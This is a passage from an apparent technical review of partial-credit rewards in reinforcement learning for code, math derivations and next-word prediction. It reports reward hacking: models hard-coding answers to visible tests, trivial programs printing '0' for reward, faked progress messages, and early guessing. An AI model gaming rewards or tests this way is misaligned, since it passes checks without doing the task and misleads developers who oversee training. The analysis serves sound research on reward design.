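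Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem is right 5% of the time, runs with wrong output 45% of the time and crashes the other 50%. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14, while a program that just prints "0" gets 0.2 every time. The honest attempt becomes the better choice only when its average reward exceeds 0.2, but a policy that has stopped attempting the problems gets little training on them.

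Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried a reward for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, and the models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. The researchers dropped partial credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale, which gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, so a program that prints "0" gets more than half of the full reward.

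An agent rewarded for visible signs of progress can also learn to fake them. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit when an agent's program reaches stages such as loading the data and training a model. The software detects these stages from messages the program prints. A separate copy of the language model inserts the print statements. If the agent wrote them itself, it could print "loaded data" without loading any.

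Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes seems safer, because trivial programs usually pass few. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward, holding everything else fixed. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with the all-or-nothing result first in each pair.

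| Model and algorithm | One attempt | At least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. For 97% of the training problems, either both versions of that model could solve the problem at least once or neither could. The pass-rate reward also lowered the results for 16 attempts in all four comparisons.

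A lack of detail in the reward was not the cause, since 77.5% of the response groups whose rewards differed had at least three distinct reward values. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program that cannot handle large inputs may pass most tests, while a sound algorithm with one wrong index may fail nearly all of them. When no response in a group passed every test, the updates from partly successful programs pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

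Other researchers have changed the formula for partial credit. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, so passing the first five of ten tests earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Beyond Binary* (2026) weights the tests by difficulty. Li and colleagues tried their own difficulty weighting, but it did not improve on the all-or-nothing reward (40.4% against 40.6% for one attempt).

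### Credit for results on the way to a solution

In a long derivation, some intermediate results are needed for everything that follows. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, reward a policy for reaching such results. They take a reference solution and list its intermediate results and final answer as $n$ points. Let $\phi_k$ be the number of points that a response has reached by the end of segment $k$. The segment's reward is

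$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}.$$

The rewards telescope, so a response's total is the number of points it has reached by the end. A later mistake does not take points away, much as with the running-maximum rule. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets a failed response keep its credit, so the policy can still learn when every response fails.

Keeping that credit could change which policy is best. Suppose a reference solution has ten points, including the answer. A correct solution by another route might reach only three of them, while a failed attempt that follows the reference closely earns nine. The method avoids this with a rule called shortcutting, which also counts a point as reached once the response has reached every point that depends on it. Every point leads to the answer, so any response with the correct answer earns all ten.

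Fu and colleagues prove that, with shortcutting, the best policies under these rewards are the same as under the outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer with probability 1. This holds because no response can earn more than $n$, and only a response with the right answer earns that much, so a policy averages $n$ only if it always gets the right answer.

Without this condition, the best policy under the outcome reward can differ from the best under point matching. Suppose a task has three intermediate points and an answer. One policy gets the answer half the time and otherwise reaches nothing, for an average of 2 points out of 4. Another always reaches the three intermediate points but never the answer, for an average of 3. The first policy scores higher under the outcome reward, and the second scores higher under point matching. A third policy that always reached the answer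 would average 4 and score highest under both. The theorem also doesn't cover policies that fall short of the best, so training that stops early can still settle on the wrong one.

The experiments compared the rewards on synthetic word problems that take more and more steps to solve. All methods trained Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens, and a Gemini model judged which points each response had reached. The table gives success rates.

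| Reward | Difficulty 8 | Difficulty 16 | Difficulty 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| VeriFree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, one total per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to segments | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Point matching had no advantage over VeriFree on the easiest problems, where the outcome reward also worked. It was clearly better on longer problems, and on the longest only the version that credited segments helped much. This fits the paper's theory. If a solution has $n$ points and the policy reaches each one with probability $p$ once it has the earlier ones, the outcome reward's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. With $p = 0.8$, going from 8 points to 24 reduces that ratio sixfold.

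Rewarding the logical correctness of each segment did poorly, presumably because a sentence can be correct without bringing the answer any closer.

Results on ordinary mathematics problems were mixed. On the 2025 AIME, point matching solved 53.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56.0% for GRPO and 56.9% for VeriFree. On the 2025 HMMT, it solved 37.9%, compared with 35.4% for GRPO and 35.8% for VeriFree. Its advantage was clearer on a set of problems that the starting model had never solved in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens each.

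On that set, a policy trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens did better than one trained with 8,000 when both had 16,000 tokens at test time. With 8,000 tokens, the policy could occasionally finish, and it learned to stop early and guess the answer. With 4,000, it never succeeded, so all of its reward came from intermediate results. The theorem's condition fails under such a short limit, but this helped here because the test allowed more time.

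### Soft credit for a near miss

Soft credit gives a response a reward that varies smoothly with how close it came to being correct, instead of adding up credit for finished parts. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to predicting the next word of a text, where several words are often plausible. The policy receives the text and generates reasoning about what could come next. A frozen language model then receives only that reasoning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the word that actually followed.

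Soft credit can rank failed attempts, which is useful when exact successes are rare. Suppose a model must predict the next word after "The dizzy marathon runner grabbed a bottle of", and the correct word is "water". Under soft credit, reasoning that narrows the choice to drinks earns some reward, and reasoning that points to water earns more. An exact-match reward gives zero to both "juice" and "paint".

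The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on ten reasoning benchmarks. The table averages the ten scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Exact-match reward | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Soft credit | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Soft credit avoided the harm that the exact-match reward caused, but it performed barely better than no training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods used different prompts and the exact-match version required the policy to commit to a word. Shen and colleagues present finer credit as an advantage but offer no guarantee that it helps.

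Soft credit also doesn't teach a policy to write reasoning that leaves several next words plausible. Suppose the next word is "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40%. Reasoning that leads the scorer to predict those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Reasoning that leads it to put all its probability on "nurse" earns an average of 0.60. The researchers saw reasoning that settled on one word too early, and they added a penalty when the scorer's prediction strayed too far from the one it would make from the original text. When people judged which reasoning covered the plausible words best, they chose the version with the penalty in 83% of cases and the version without it in 52%, with ties allowed.

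### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most useful when the policy almost never succeeds completely, since an all-or-nothing reward then gives it almost nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues, cited by Shang and colleagues, found that starting with partial rewards and switching to all-or-nothing ones later helped in this situation. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch after a third of training and saw no clear gain. Their models could already solve many of the problems, so they needed less help at the start.

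The credited part must also lead towards a complete solution. An intermediate result that later steps depend on does this, but a program's ability to run, or to pass the easy tests, often does not. Whether a feature is a good sign can also depend on the task. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, graded word overlap helped with factual questions and hurt with arithmetic.

Too much credit for part of a task does harm even when the part is well chosen. The easiest response that earns partial credit should score lower than a real attempt by the current policy, and a developer can check this before training by scoring a few empty or trivial responses. Full success should earn more than any combination of parts, and the policy must be able to achieve it within the length limit. If the policy already completes the easy part most of the time, further credit for that part mainly reinforces the policy's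 current behavior.

These conditions are harder to check for long free-form text. A developer can list trivial programs, but an essay can be empty in far more ways, and a judge may not recognise them all. None of the experiments with partial credit used people to grade long open-ended answers. Unlike code, short constraints and mathematical derivations, an essay usually has no clear definition of complete success.
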